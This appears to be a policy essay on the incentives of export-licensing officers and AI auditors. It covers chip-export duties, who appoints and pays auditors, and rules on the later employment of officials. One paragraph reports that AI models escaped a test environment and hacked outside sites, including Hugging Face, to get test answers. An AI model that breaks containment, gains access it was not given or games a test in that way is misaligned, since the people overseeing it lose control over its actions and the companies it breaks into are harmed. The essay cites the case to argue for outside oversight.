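Defenders of the duty can say that the chips are imports when customs taxes them, and that the government does not have to refund import duty on goods that are later re-exported. Critics can answer that the duty is in effect an export tax, because the chips enter only because BIS requires it and most chips that stay in the country are exempt. No court appears to have settled the question. Nvidia is the company best placed to challenge the duty, but it has little reason to sue for a refund because it would risk losing the licences.

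### Whether the money changed any decision

No published evidence shows that revenue changed the outcome of any licence application. There is better evidence that it influenced the policy of allowing the sales. Trump announced the sales and the fee as one bargain, and Meeks says that Nvidia's lawyer, Teter, testified that the president personally negotiated the government's cut with Huang. Meeks is a political opponent of Trump describing a closed session, so his account needs some caution, but Teter was well placed to know.

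Kessler pressed BIS staff to approve H200 sales quickly, according to three unnamed people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. Two of them said he sometimes told staff to approve sales over the objections of other departments. Stanciuc (2026) summarises these claims in *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official* without independently verifying them, and does not give revenue as Kessler's motive.

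Other motives could explain the pressure equally well. Kessler was eager for a good relationship with Huang and took his cue from Lutnick and Trump, according to Bloomberg reporting in The Straits Times' *Nvidia crisis spurs scrutiny of US agency that oversees chip curbs*. Nvidia also gave $25 million towards Trump's White House ballroom before the H200 decision, though Tom's Hardware notes that Meeks offered no evidence that the gift was a condition of the licences.

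Nvidia's influence extended to the licence conditions. Teter said that Kessler sent him draft security conditions for H200 sales in early 2026, according to *Top Five Takeaways From NVIDIA General Counsel Tim Teter’s Transcribed Interview* (2026), a summary by the Republican majority of the House Foreign Affairs Committee. Teter passed the draft to Chinese buyers, including Alibaba and ByteDance, collected their edits and presented their position on a call with several government departments. A regulator can become this close to the companies it regulates even when the government does not tax their sales.

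The share of chips approved is also weak evidence against the revenue theory. By 11 May 2026, BIS had approved about a quarter of the chips that Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell. A government interested only in the money would presumably have approved more, although the rule's limit on volume may have reduced the total.

Better data might not show whether the charge affects approvals. The charge and the looser review policy began on the same day, so comparing approvals before and after cannot separate their effects. Researchers could instead compare similar applications that would have brought in different amounts of duty, but the approvals came from only 21 applications.

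### Keeping revenue out of the decision

BIS could do a little about this itself by keeping estimates of duty out of the licence file, requiring written reasons that refer only to security and the other legal criteria, and recording every contact between its leaders and an applicant. These steps would help officers resist pressure and help investigators find it later. They would not stop a president from trading a change of policy for a share of the proceeds.

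Only Congress can do much about that. It could abolish the charge, or fix it in law at a rate officials cannot negotiate. It could also require the Treasury to publish the duty collected each quarter alongside the number of chips BIS approved. The AI Overwatch Act, one of several pending bills, would let Congress block licences for advanced chips bound for countries such as China, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*. Members of Congress also have an interest in the revenue, because they spend it, but they would have to vote in public.

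### When penalties become the target

Fines for breaking export rules also bring money to the government, and are a tempting measure of success. BIS reports about $324 million in penalties for 2025, up from $16 million for 2024. If Congress funds the several hundred enforcement posts that BIS has requested, it will want to see results, and a twentyfold rise in penalties looks like strong evidence of them.

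A few large cases can produce a rise like that. In July 2025 Cadence Design Systems, which makes chip-design software, agreed to pay BIS about $95 million over sales to a Chinese military university. That was nearly six times the total for 2024. In 2023 the disk-drive maker Seagate agreed to pay $300 million for selling to Huawei. Another case that size would have raised the 2024 total to $316 million, almost the same as the 2025 total, even if investigators had done nothing else differently.

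The penalty total can also rise while important enforcement work stops. According to unnamed insiders quoted in CBS News' *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say*, dozens of investigations into suspected transfers of Nvidia chips to China nearly stopped in 2025 because of interference by Lutnick and Kessler. Lutnick's spokesman called the allegation that Lutnick interfered in cases completely false. If the insiders are right, BIS's penalties rose twentyfold in the same year that some of its most important cases stalled.

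A penalty target would probably also push investigators towards the wrong cases. Large American companies have money, lawyers and a reputation to protect, so they tend to settle. A front company in Hong Kong can close overnight and pay nothing, although stopping it may prevent more harm. Investigators who warn a company before it breaks the rules also collect less in penalties.

American tax collectors work under a law meant to keep the money they bring in from influencing their decisions. Section 1204 of the Internal Revenue Service Restructuring and Reform Act of 1998 bars the agency (IRS) from using records of enforcement results to evaluate employees, or to set or suggest quotas for them. It also requires the agency to judge staff on whether they treat taxpayers fairly. Supervisors must certify every quarter whether they have complied, and an inspector general checks compliance every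 year.

The checks exist because hearings and internal audits in 1997 and 1998 found that managers were still using enforcement figures, despite a narrower ban that Congress had passed in 1988. The inspector general's reviews since then have mostly found compliance, with occasional violations and more frequent gaps in the paperwork. But these reviews rely largely on appraisals and other written records, so they could easily miss a manager who mentions a target only in conversation.

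Enforcement fell steeply at the same time. The IRS seized property about 10,000 times in fiscal 1997 and only 161 times in fiscal 1999. Section 1204 was not the only cause, because the same Act gave taxpayers new rights of appeal and made certain kinds of misconduct grounds for dismissal, which made staff cautious. But the fall suggests that enforcement can suffer when an agency removes a bad performance measure without replacing it.

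BIS could adopt a similar ban covering penalties, duty and the value of licensed exports, and apply it to offices as well as individuals. Managers would still need a way to notice an investigator who does nothing. They could review a sample of closed cases to check that the decisions were sound, and track how many serious leads investigators follow up and how long they take. BIS should still publish the penalty total and list the largest cases separately, because the public has a right to know what companies paid.

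## Deciding who appoints and pays an AI developer's auditor

Licensing officers draw a government salary, so their agency can at least try to keep export revenue out of their decisions. But AI developers usually hire and pay the private auditors who examine their models.

Anyone setting up an audit has to decide who selects the auditor, who pays it, who can dismiss it and who reads the full report. The table lists the usual answers under five arrangements, although a law or contract can change any of them.

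| Arrangement | Who selects | Who pays | Who can dismiss | Who sees the full report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer hires an auditor | Developer | Developer | Developer, by hiring someone else next time | Developer, and others if a law or contract requires it |
| Developers fund a pool | Regulator or independent fund | All developers, through a levy | Regulator or fund | Regulator or fund, and the developer |
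| A government institute audits | Government | Taxpayers | Ministers, by cutting the budget | Government and the developer |
| An insurer audits what it covers | Insurer, but the developer picks the insurer | Insurer, out of premiums | Insurer, or the developer by switching insurers | Insurer |
| Evaluators work inside the company | Depends on the agreement | Depends on the agreement | Developer, by withdrawing access, unless a law prevents it | Depends on the agreement |

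A developer's power to dismiss its auditor probably does more harm than the fact that it pays the auditor. Suppose an audit firm has four clients that each pay it $5 million a year (these numbers are invented), and one of them will leave if it gets a harsh report. Softening the report saves the firm $5 million a year. If the regulator finds out and revokes the firm's licence, the firm loses all four clients, or $20 million a year. A firm that cares only about money will therefore soften the report unless the chance of losing its licence is above 25%.

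If a regulator assigns the auditor, the developer cannot switch to another one, so the auditor gains nothing by being lenient. Even a small chance of losing its licence is then a reason to report honestly. But if the fee is fixed, the auditor still makes more profit by testing less.

### What happened when pollution auditors stopped working for the polluter

The best evidence on who should appoint and pay auditors comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Factories there with a high potential to pollute had to submit a yearly environmental audit to the state regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. The state barred auditors from working for the same factory for more than three years in a row.

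Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment with the regulator on 473 factories. They left about half under the old system. For the rest, chosen at random, they changed several things together:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee, high enough to cover the cost of a proper audit.
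- Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' pollution readings.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings agreed better with these back-checks earned more.

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit for particulates (soot and dust), while independent measurements showed that 59% did. The false readings clustered just below the limit, which suggests that auditors often wrote down a convenient number without measuring anything.

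Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit. Many audit firms worked under both systems in the same year, and the same firm reported more truthfully at the factories where the pool paid it. The improvement therefore came from the change in incentives, not from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones.

The factories' emissions also fell by 0.21 standard deviations relative to the other group. This was a modest drop on average, and the dirtiest factories made most of the reductions. Owners presumably cleaned up because the regulator punished extreme violations most heavily and could now see which factories were far over the limit.

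The experiment cannot show which change produced the results, because every factory in the new system got all of them. Random assignment might have been enough, or it might have achieved little without the back-checks. The higher fee may also have mattered, since some auditors under the old system earned too little to measure properly. The accuracy bonus came later than the other changes, but its effect can't be isolated either, because it started in the same year for all the auditors in the new system, when they already had a year's experience of back-checks. A government that copies only the random assignment therefore has no evidence that it will get the same results.

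Assigning auditors would also be harder in AI. Gujarat had hundreds of factories and many auditors, while AI has only a few leading developers and few firms able to examine them. If only three firms were qualified, a developer could guess which would audit it next year, and each firm would know that it would audit the same developers again. The Gujarat result also applies less well to judgements about a company's safety procedures than to tests of a model.

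### Why credit ratings rose when borrowers began to pay

A credit rating is closer to that kind of judgement. It grades how likely a borrower is to repay a bond, and it may take years to find out whether the grade was right. Two American rating agencies, Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P), originally charged the investors who read their ratings. Moody's started charging corporate borrowers in 1970, and S&P followed in 1974.

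*Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares Moody's and S&P's ratings of the same bonds before and after S&P joined Moody's in charging borrowers. While only Moody's charged borrowers, S&P gave lower ratings than Moody's did. After S&P began charging them too, its ratings rose until the two agencies' ratings no longer differed. They rose only for bonds where S&P had most to gain by being generous, such as those likely to bring in larger fees.

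Using Moody's as a benchmark rules out most general changes in the economy as an explanation for the higher ratings. The study does not show that those ratings were wrong, since S&P could have been too harsh before. But nothing about the bonds themselves explains why their ratings should have risen when a different party paid. The study also usefully complements the Gujarat evidence because it covers desk-based judgement by large, reputable firms.

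After many highly rated bundles of mortgages failed in the 2008 financial crisis, Senator Al Franken proposed that a board under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), rather than the issuer, choose the agency that gives each such product its first rating. The Senate adopted his amendment 64 to 35 in May 2010. House and Senate negotiators then replaced it with an instruction to the SEC to study the problem and set up an assignment system if it judged one necessary or appropriate. The SEC published its study in 2012, held a public discussion in 2013 and never created the board. Issuers still choose and pay their raters. Legislators who want to assign AI auditors should therefore write the assignment and a starting date into the law itself.

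### What the new AI laws leave to the developer

Illinois's SB 315 is the only state law in America that requires outside audits of leading AI developers. *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), a guide to SB 315 by the law firm Latham & Watkins, explains that developers of the most capable models must have an annual audit from January 2028 if their yearly revenue exceeds $500 million. The developer hires the auditor and may pay it, but not on terms that depend on the result. Neither may have a financial interest in the other.

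The ban on contingent fees doesn't remove the auditor's bigger incentive, which is to keep the client. In the example of the firm with four clients, no contract ties the $5 million to this year's findings, but the firm expects to lose next year's contract if the client is unhappy. The Illinois rules don't prevent the client from switching auditors.

In Illinois, developers must give their auditors all the material reasonably necessary for the audit, but may forbid them to copy it or take it off the premises. The developer receives the full report. Within 30 days, it must publish a summary and a redacted version, and send a redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) points out that no state body has an explicit right to the unredacted report. The developer therefore decides, at least at first, which parts of the audit the regulator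 can read.

The audit also covers only whether the developer has substantially complied with the Act. The Act requires the developer to follow its own published safety framework, so a company with a weak framework could pass. Under the Act's penalty clause (Illinois General Assembly, *SB0315*), a developer that skips the audit owes at most $1 million the first time, which is 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest company covered. The clause sets no penalty for an auditor who does poor work.

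California has done nearly the opposite by regulating auditors without requiring anyone to hire them. From January 2029, only firms on a state register may sell audits of the controls that an AI system needs to comply with state law, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). These firms must not audit their own work or have interests in a client that would impair their independence, but reasonable pay for the audit does not count as such an interest. The auditor gives the client a report, which must list anything in scope that the auditor did not assess and any serious gaps in its access. This should make it harder for a developer to get a clean report by withholding records. Anyone can report misconduct, and the state can remove a firm from the register after giving it a chance to correct the problem.

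Reports conflict on whether California's companion bill, SB 813, became law. The Institute for Law & AI's *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* states that it failed. According to LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026), both chambers passed it on 30 August 2026, the Assembly by 67 to 6 and the Senate by 39 to 0. It became law on 9 September.

Early versions of SB 813 would have let the attorney general approve private certifiers, and would have given a certified developer a defence against lawsuits over harm its AI caused. The final text in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) instead requires a state agency to write rules by January 2028 for designating independent verification organisations (IVOs). A court may treat an audit done to the agency's standards as relevant, but not as conclusive. An IVO may charge the company it assesses market-rate fees if they do not depend on the result. It must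 report each year on changes in its funding that affect its independence.

Connecticut went further in 2026 with a multi-year pilot that lets its consumer-protection department approve up to five IVOs. The Institute for Law & AI's essay reports that an IVO's certificate would help a company in court but not fully protect it.

The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress sponsored by three Republicans and three Democrats, would require the largest developers to undergo continuing assessment by licensed IVOs. It would also override state laws that impose new auditing duties on developers, according to the bill tracker BillTrack50, so it would probably displace the Illinois audits. The bill was before the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September, as LegiScan's *US HB9925* shows, and will expire with the current Congress on 3 January 2027 unless it passes first.

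The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories agree to have qualified outside evaluators test models that pose systemic risks. They can skip the outside testing if the model is as safe as one already assessed, or if they search early and find nobody qualified. The developer appoints the evaluator, and the EU's AI Office receives any report.

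| Rule | Status | Who chooses and pays | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Law, with audits from January 2028 | Developer | Developer in full, the state and public in redacted form |
| California AB 1405 | Law, with a register from January 2029 | The client | The client |
| California SB 813 | Law, with rules due by January 2028 | The client, if it wants an audit | No rule for individual audits |
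| FRONTIER Act | Bill | Typically the developer | Federal overseers |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary | Developer | Developer and the AI Office |

In the White House accord of 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agreed that each company would have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. The accord is voluntary, and no court could enforce it.

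### The case for letting verifiers compete

The FRONTIER Act and the Connecticut pilot draw on an idea that Gillian Hadfield, a law and AI scholar at Johns Hopkins University, calls regulatory markets. In such a market, the government decides what result it wants, such as keeping the risk of a catastrophe acceptably low. It licenses several private organisations to check whether developers achieve that result, and requires each developer to hire one of them. The organisations choose their own tests and compete to improve them.

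Supporters argue that legislators understand these models less well than the companies that build them, and that a test written into law would soon be out of date. They expect private verifiers to hire better experts and change their methods faster. In *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework*, Freedman and Hadfield (2026) add that a guaranteed market would draw experts out of the AI companies, where most of them now work. Freedman runs Fathom, a non-profit that turned a similar plan by the policy analyst Dean Ball into model legislation and was the official source of SB 813, according to the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026).

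Freedman and Hadfield's main example is a set of break-ins that AI companies disclosed in July 2026. OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, to get the test answers. Anthropic then searched its records and found that its models had broken into three outside companies months earlier, without anyone noticing at the time. The public learned of the break-ins only because the companies chose to report them. The example supports having some outside check but doesn't favor any particular way of paying for it. An auditor whose contract covered only a finished model's answers to dangerous questions would also have missed the break-ins.

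Competition can also reward leniency over accuracy, because a developer knows immediately whether a verifier is lenient, while the public may never find out whether it is accurate. If three verifiers are strict and one is lax, the lax one can expect the most business, which gives the other three a reason to loosen their standards. The Institute for Law & AI's essay calls this a key flaw in the current proposals, because developers would typically select and pay their own verifiers.

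Fathom answers that the government could revoke a verifier's licence when its work "does not hold up in the field". This would deter bad work if it were discovered often enough. Catastrophes are too rare to show which verifiers do bad work, but lesser failures like the July break-ins are more common, and a regulator could check who had approved the containment measures that failed. The regulator would first have to learn about the failures, which again depends on the developer choosing to report them unless reporting is compulsory.

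The threat of revoking a verifier's licence is also less credible when there are few verifiers. If Connecticut approves five verifiers and each has a few large clients, revoking one licence could leave several companies without an approved verifier. Latham & Watkins expect a shortage of firms qualified for the Illinois audits, because traditional auditors may lack knowledge of AI safety and AI safety researchers may lack audit experience. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits for Congress, would monitor whether the market has enough capacity, according to PolicyRisk's *HR9925*, a commercial summary of the bill.

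The more a certificate is worth, the harder a developer will look for an easy verifier. *Liability for misuse of models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, explains that Ball's plan would make certification optional and protect certified developers from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. That protection could be worth billions of dollars, so a developer would have a strong reason to shop around. California's final law offers much less, so developers have less reason to shop around but also little reason to seek an audit.

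Brundage and colleagues accept private auditors but want to limit this shopping. They recommend standard terms of engagement, compulsory disclosure of financial ties and urgent work on ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on their clients. They also propose an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw accreditation, modelled on the American board that inspects the accountants of listed companies. Their contributors include staff of METR, Apollo Research, Fathom and an AI insurance company, which could all gain from a larger audit market. Their support for private auditing is therefore less persuasive than their concern about how clients pay for it.

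### Making an insurer bear the loss

The Institute for Law & AI's essay proposes compulsory liability insurance instead. The insurer pays if an AI model causes harm, so it has its own reason to inspect developers carefully and charge careless ones more. Unlike a verifier, which only loses a client if it is too strict, an insurer loses money when it accepts a false assurance.

Insurers may even do more for safety than developers would. Another Institute for Law & AI essay uses fire insurance as an example. Fireproofing a house also protects its neighbours, which doesn't benefit the owner but does benefit a company that insures the whole street. That company therefore has more reason than the owner to pay for fireproofing. Similarly, a company that insured most AI developers could gain from safety research that no single developer would fund.

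The main weakness is that insurance policies cap payouts. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a model has a 0.1% chance each year of causing $100 billion of harm, and the insurer would pay at most $1 billion. A deeper audit would cost $2 million and halve the risk.

| | Expected yearly loss | Yearly saving from the deeper audit |
|---|---|---|
| Insurer | $1 million | $0.5 million |
| Everyone affected | $100 million | $50 million |

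The audit's benefit to the public is 25 times its cost, but the insurer would lose $1.5 million by paying for it. Raising the policy's limit to $10 billion would make the audit worthwhile for the insurer, but few insurers could pay a claim that large. A developer with too little money to pay for the harm it causes has the same problem, so it would not buy the extra cover.

Bad judgement is also hard to detect when losses are rare. At a 0.1% yearly risk, an insurer has a 98% chance of going 20 years without a claim, so managers who set the premium far too low would look successful for their whole careers. Car insurers use data from thousands of accidents a year to decide which drivers to charge more, but an insurer of AI catastrophes would have to rely on forecasts and near misses.

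Insurers may also not want the job. AIG, Great American and WR Berkley have asked regulators for permission to limit their liability for mistakes by AI agents and chatbots, according to Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* explains that insurers cannot see which models their customers run or whether the safety controls those customers describe exist. It adds that insurance against hacking took about 20 years to mature, and that insurers learned to price the risk without reducing it because they never found a way to check customers' security. Freedman and Hadfield expect independent audits to supply the missing information. If they are right, insurance cannot replace good auditors because it depends on them.

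Two proposals are meant to avoid the limits of private insurance. Trout (2024) proposes that the government insure against AI disasters. Developers of models above a certain size would pay a compulsory fee for each training run, based on the risk and probably on the computing power used. The government could cover far larger losses than a private insurer, but its officials would not lose their own money if they set the fee too low. A fee based on computing power would also do little to reward careful developers.

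*Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable*, published by AI Frontiers, proposes catastrophe bonds for AI developers. Investors would place money in a separate fund and receive regular payments from the developer. They would lose that money if an AI disaster defined in the contract occurred. The price of the bonds would show how safe investors think the developer is. But it is difficult to define in advance a disaster that has never happened, and investors would still need someone to inspect the developer.

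### Government auditors and evaluators inside the company

A government institute does not have to keep the developer as a client. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compared nine auditing systems in American and European industries, from aircraft certification to company accounts. Public bodies tended to do more of the auditing themselves where failures could harm many people outside the company, the audit required sensitive information and a few companies dominated the industry. In nuclear cybersecurity, which meets all three conditions, public bodies judge the evidence and share the work of collecting it with the operators.

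Stein and colleagues conclude that governments should take a direct part in the most safety-critical AI tests, especially those that need access to a model's internal workings. They would have private firms, under public oversight, run the tests that need only a model's answers and audit company-wide governance and security. They estimate that a large jurisdiction such as the US or EU might need hundreds of staff.

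The study describes what governments do but does not measure whether it works. It assumes that an auditing system performs well when it suits the conditions of its industry. Its division of labour is also debatable, because company-wide audits involve the most judgement, which makes it easiest for a private auditor to please a client unnoticed.

Public auditors can be pressured by their superiors. The accounts of Kessler and Lutnick's involvement in chip licensing show how political leaders might pressure technical staff to approve a sale. A government that hopes to lead the world in AI, or has bought a developer's models for its armed forces, may not want its institute to publish unfavorable findings. Fixed terms for the institute's director and a duty to publish at least a summary of its findings would make such pressure harder to hide.

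The newest proposal is to embed third-party evaluators inside AI developers. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to doing this. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI. An evaluator who is there every day can notice a skipped test or a worried engineer that a yearly audit would miss, and can examine models before the company uses them internally.

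The evaluators' independence will depend on the details of these pledges. If the company can end their access at will, it can effectively dismiss them, whoever pays their salaries. They would also work with the company's staff every day, and might come to share their assumptions. American bank regulators have had this problem with examiners who work inside large banks. A 2009 review for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York by David Beim, a finance professor, found that the Bank's supervisors were too deferential to the banks they oversaw, even though those banks neither chose nor dismissed them. An evaluator needs a home organisation outside the company and the right to report to a regulator without the company's permission.

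### A pool that developers cannot control

The arrangement closest to the Gujarat experiment would pool developers' money and have someone else choose the auditors, but no current AI law does this. Koivula and Tlaie (2025) propose such an arrangement in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*. Each leading company would contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or about $10 million to $50 million by their estimate. An independent non-profit would select and pay the assessors and move them to a different company after a set period. Assessors would also have a protected way to report interference.

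Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, should start the fund. That would be quick, but companies that contribute voluntarily can threaten to stop if the fund sends them strict assessors. Having several developers pay instead of one would then help less than it seems, because they share an interest in mild audits. A compulsory levy would prevent developers from threatening to withhold their contributions.

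Illinois already has much of what it would need to assign auditors and charge developers for them. Its emergency management agency must charge large developers a share of the cost of administering the Act. If legislators added the cost of audits to that fee and let the agency assign the auditors, developers would still pay for audits but no longer choose who conducts them. A developer should be able to object to an auditor with a conflict of interest or poor security, but not to name the replacement. The agency would also need a right to the full report and a budget for back-checks, since the experiment gives no reason to expect assignment to work without them.

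The agency may lack the expertise to judge auditors, and with few qualified firms it may have little choice about which to send. If developers must keep choosing their own auditors for a few years, legislators could at least require them to appoint an auditor for several years and get the regulator's approval before dismissing it early. The auditor would then have less reason to fear that a strict report would lose it the job, except in the last year of its term.

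## Setting pay, promotion and later-employment rules for individual staff

Licensing officers and auditors want good pay, promotion and perhaps a better job later. They can sometimes get these by pleasing an exporter or a developer, even if their organisation is formally independent or a regulator chose the audit firm. Some rules therefore have to apply to individuals.

| Incentive | Possible effect on a licensing officer | Possible effect on an AI auditor | Rule that addresses it |
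|---|---|---|---|
| Bonus for volume | Closes cases without tracing the buyer's owners | Runs quick tests and skips hard ones | Flat salary, with colleagues reviewing a sample of the work |
| Pay that depends on the result | Approves a doubtful sale | Passes a weak safeguard | A ban that covers staff as well as firms |
| Promotion for keeping clients happy | Avoids refusals that a large exporter would complain about | Softens findings so that the developer renews the contract | Promotion based on the quality of the work |
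| Shares | Gains when a chipmaker sells more | Gains when a launch goes well | Divestment, or recusal from the case |
| Hope of a later job | Goes easy on exporters and their law firms | Goes easy on developers | A waiting period and early disclosure of job talks |
| Fear after an unwelcome finding | Approves what superiors want, to keep the post | Holds back a finding that could end access | Protected written dissent, and guaranteed access |

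### Pay and promotion that depend on the result

American rules forbid financial auditors to charge a fee that depends on what the audit finds. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) sets the same rule for its tests of AI models. If the ban covers only the contract between the developer and the audit firm, the firm can charge a fixed fee and still give its lead auditor a bonus when the client renews. The ban should therefore also cover how the firm pays its auditors.

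Paying auditors for each hazard they find would create the opposite bias. Software companies pay outsiders who report bugs, but they can reproduce a bug before they pay. There is no such check on an auditor's judgement that a company's safety team has too little influence, so an auditor who earned $10,000 for each such finding would have a reason to report doubtful ones. BIS should not reward licensing officers for refusing applications either.

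Promotion can act like a delayed contingent fee. Trompeter (1994), in *The Effect of Partner Compensation Schemes and Generally Accepted Accounting Principles on Audit Partner Judgment*, presented partners at large accounting firms with a hypothetical dispute with a client. Those whose pay depended more on keeping clients were less willing to require the client to lower its reported profit. American rules now bar audit partners from earning bonuses for selling other services to the companies they audit, but their pay may still rise with audit fees.

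An AI audit firm could be stricter by having someone outside the audit team negotiate renewals and by ignoring client revenue when deciding promotions. BIS has no clients to keep, but its managers hear complaints and praise from exporters. Managers should check this feedback against the case file before letting it affect a licensing officer's appraisal.

### Patent examiners and the law firms that hired them

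Many American patent examiners leave after a few years for law firms that file patent applications. At 2024 rates, an examiner with two years' service earned roughly $75,000 to $104,000, while a new patent attorney could earn up to $160,000. In *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture*, Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018) linked about a million applications to the examiners who decided them and to the firms that later hired those examiners.

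Examiners granted 12.6% to 17.6% more patents to the firms that later hired them than to other firms. The lower figure accounts for each examiner's general leniency and each firm's success rate. The Patent Office assigns applications almost at random within each technical unit, so examiners could not pick a favoured firm's best applications.

Examiners might have joined these firms because they already admired their work, so Tabakovic and Wollmann looked for signs that examiners were seeking favour:

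- Examiners were also lenient towards other firms in the same postal district as their future employer, by about 5 percentage points, compared with 8.5 for the employer itself.
- The extra leniency towards future employers averaged 16 percentage points in years of strong job growth and 7.4 in weak years.
- Examiners who later left for law firms granted more patents to firms near their old universities, where they were more likely to end up working. Examiners who stayed at the Patent Office did not.

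Patents that examiners granted to their future employers received 21% to 27% fewer citations from later patents, which suggests that the inventions were weaker. Citations are a rough measure of quality, but together the results are strong evidence that examiners' hopes of a job influenced their decisions. They don't show that anyone struck a deal, because examiners who merely avoided annoying a possible employer would produce the same results.

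Studies of other professions give a more mixed picture. Tabakovic and Wollmann cite research showing that credit-rating analysts gave only slightly higher ratings to companies that later employed them. Research on bank examiners has tended not to find similar favouritism. Law firms that defend companies against the SEC tend to hire its harsher prosecutors, so ambitious officials can sometimes show future employers their skill by being strict.

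At BIS, the closest parallel also involves law firms. Exporters told CSIS that they had hired firms with personal connections to BIS officials, which makes those officials' own connections valuable to employers when they leave. Some officials join the industry directly. Export Compliance Daily mentions one who held senior posts at BIS and the National Security Council, then worked for the chip industry's trade association and the chipmaker GlobalFoundries. Nothing suggests that she made decisions with those jobs in mind.

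A BIS officer probably has less power than a patent examiner to approve a weak case, because other departments may review it. But the officer could still process a likely future employer's application first or propose lighter conditions for it. AI auditors may face more temptation than either, because the companies most likely to offer them better-paid jobs are often the ones they audit.

### Waiting periods before a new job

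US law bars officials from working on a case that affects a company with which they are negotiating a job. It also permanently bars former officials from representing anyone before the government on a specific case in which they personally played a substantial part. Neither rule stops an officer from joining an exporter soon after leaving BIS and advising it in private. The first rule may also start too late, because officials may favor possible employers before any job negotiations begin. Patent examiners, for example, were lenient towards nearby firms that never hired them.

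Disclosure alone doesn't seem to slow such moves. Over five years, former SEC staff filed 789 notices that they intended to represent companies before the agency, sometimes within days of leaving it, according to a Project on Government Oversight count reported by Chicago Booth.

A cooling-off period makes an officer wait before taking a job with an exporter. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the job pays $60,000 a year more than BIS does and that the officer would hold it for the last five years of a career. If being lenient raises the chance of an offer by 10 percentage points, leniency is worth $30,000 to the officer. A one-year wait removes one of those five years, which only lowers the value to $24,000. The wait lowers it further if the exporter mainly wants the officer's contacts, because they become less useful over time.

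Tabakovic and Wollmann caution that their results do not by themselves justify such waiting periods. Talented people may refuse a government job that closes off the best later ones, and the hope of a private job may make patent examiners work harder. Excluding patents granted to future and prospective employers, the patents granted by examiners who later joined law firms attracted 6% to 9% more citations than their colleagues' patents. A narrow rule would deter fewer recruits. For example, it could bar a licensing officer for one year from joining any company whose chip applications the officer handled in the previous two years, or any law firm that represented that company.

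For AI audits, Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for people who move from a developer to an auditor or from an auditor to a developer. Someone who has just left a developer could otherwise audit a system that they or their friends helped build.

### What predicts how many violations factory auditors report

Companies that buy clothes, toys or electronics from foreign factories often send auditors to check working conditions. Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, studied 16,795 of these audits at 5,819 factories in 66 countries. One large auditing company carried out all of them between 2004 and 2009. Its auditors reported an average of 6.5 violations per visit.

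The study compared different audits of the same factory, so lasting differences between factories can't explain its results. It also allowed for factories improving from one audit to the next. The auditing company said it assigned staff by language, availability and the need for a qualified leader, so it probably didn't send its strictest auditors to the worst factories.

| Feature of the audit | Difference in violations reported |
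|---|---|
| Someone on the team had audited the factory before | 4% fewer |
| Best-trained member had taken one more in-house course | 0.14 more per audit |
| All-female team, compared with all-male | About 5% more |
| Mixed team, compared with all-male | 7% more |
| A member had a postgraduate degree | No clear difference |
| The factory or its agent paid, instead of the buyer | 8% fewer |

Teams with longer-serving members also reported more violations, though each additional year of service added less. The study can't show which reports were right, and a longer list could include unfair violations. But the auditors had to answer the same yes-or-no questions at every factory, such as whether an exit was blocked, so missed violations are a likely explanation for many of the shorter lists.

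The finding about returning auditors supports rotation, but the effect is small. Having a returning auditor on the team reduced the number of violations reported by about 0.3 per audit, roughly as much as two fewer training courses did. If the returning auditor was the best-trained person on the team, replacing them with someone who had taken two fewer courses would have cancelled the gain from rotation.

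That trade-off between a fresh view and expertise matters more in AI auditing, because few people can examine the most capable models. A safety review also leaves more room for judgement than a factory checklist, so familiarity and training could both affect AI audits more. An audit firm could keep one experienced person on the team and change the leader, which would bring a fresh view without losing the firm's expertise.

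### Rotation and busy seasons in financial auditing

Financial auditing already uses rotation. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, the partner who leads the audit of a listed American company and the partner who reviews it must both hand over the work after five years. The Act also imposes a kind of cooling-off period by barring an audit firm from auditing a company whose chief executive or finance chief worked on that company's audit for the firm during the previous year.

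The evidence on rotating audit partners is mixed. *Does Mandatory Rotation of Audit Partners Improve Audit Quality?* (Lennox, Wu and Zhang, 2014) found that auditors in China corrected clients' accounts more often in a partner's last year before compulsory rotation and in the new partner's first year. The departing partner may have taken more care because a successor would soon see the work. *U.S. Audit Partner Rotations* (Laurion, Lawrence and Ryans, 2017) found no change in how often companies' accounts contained errors, although companies discovered more past errors after a new partner arrived.

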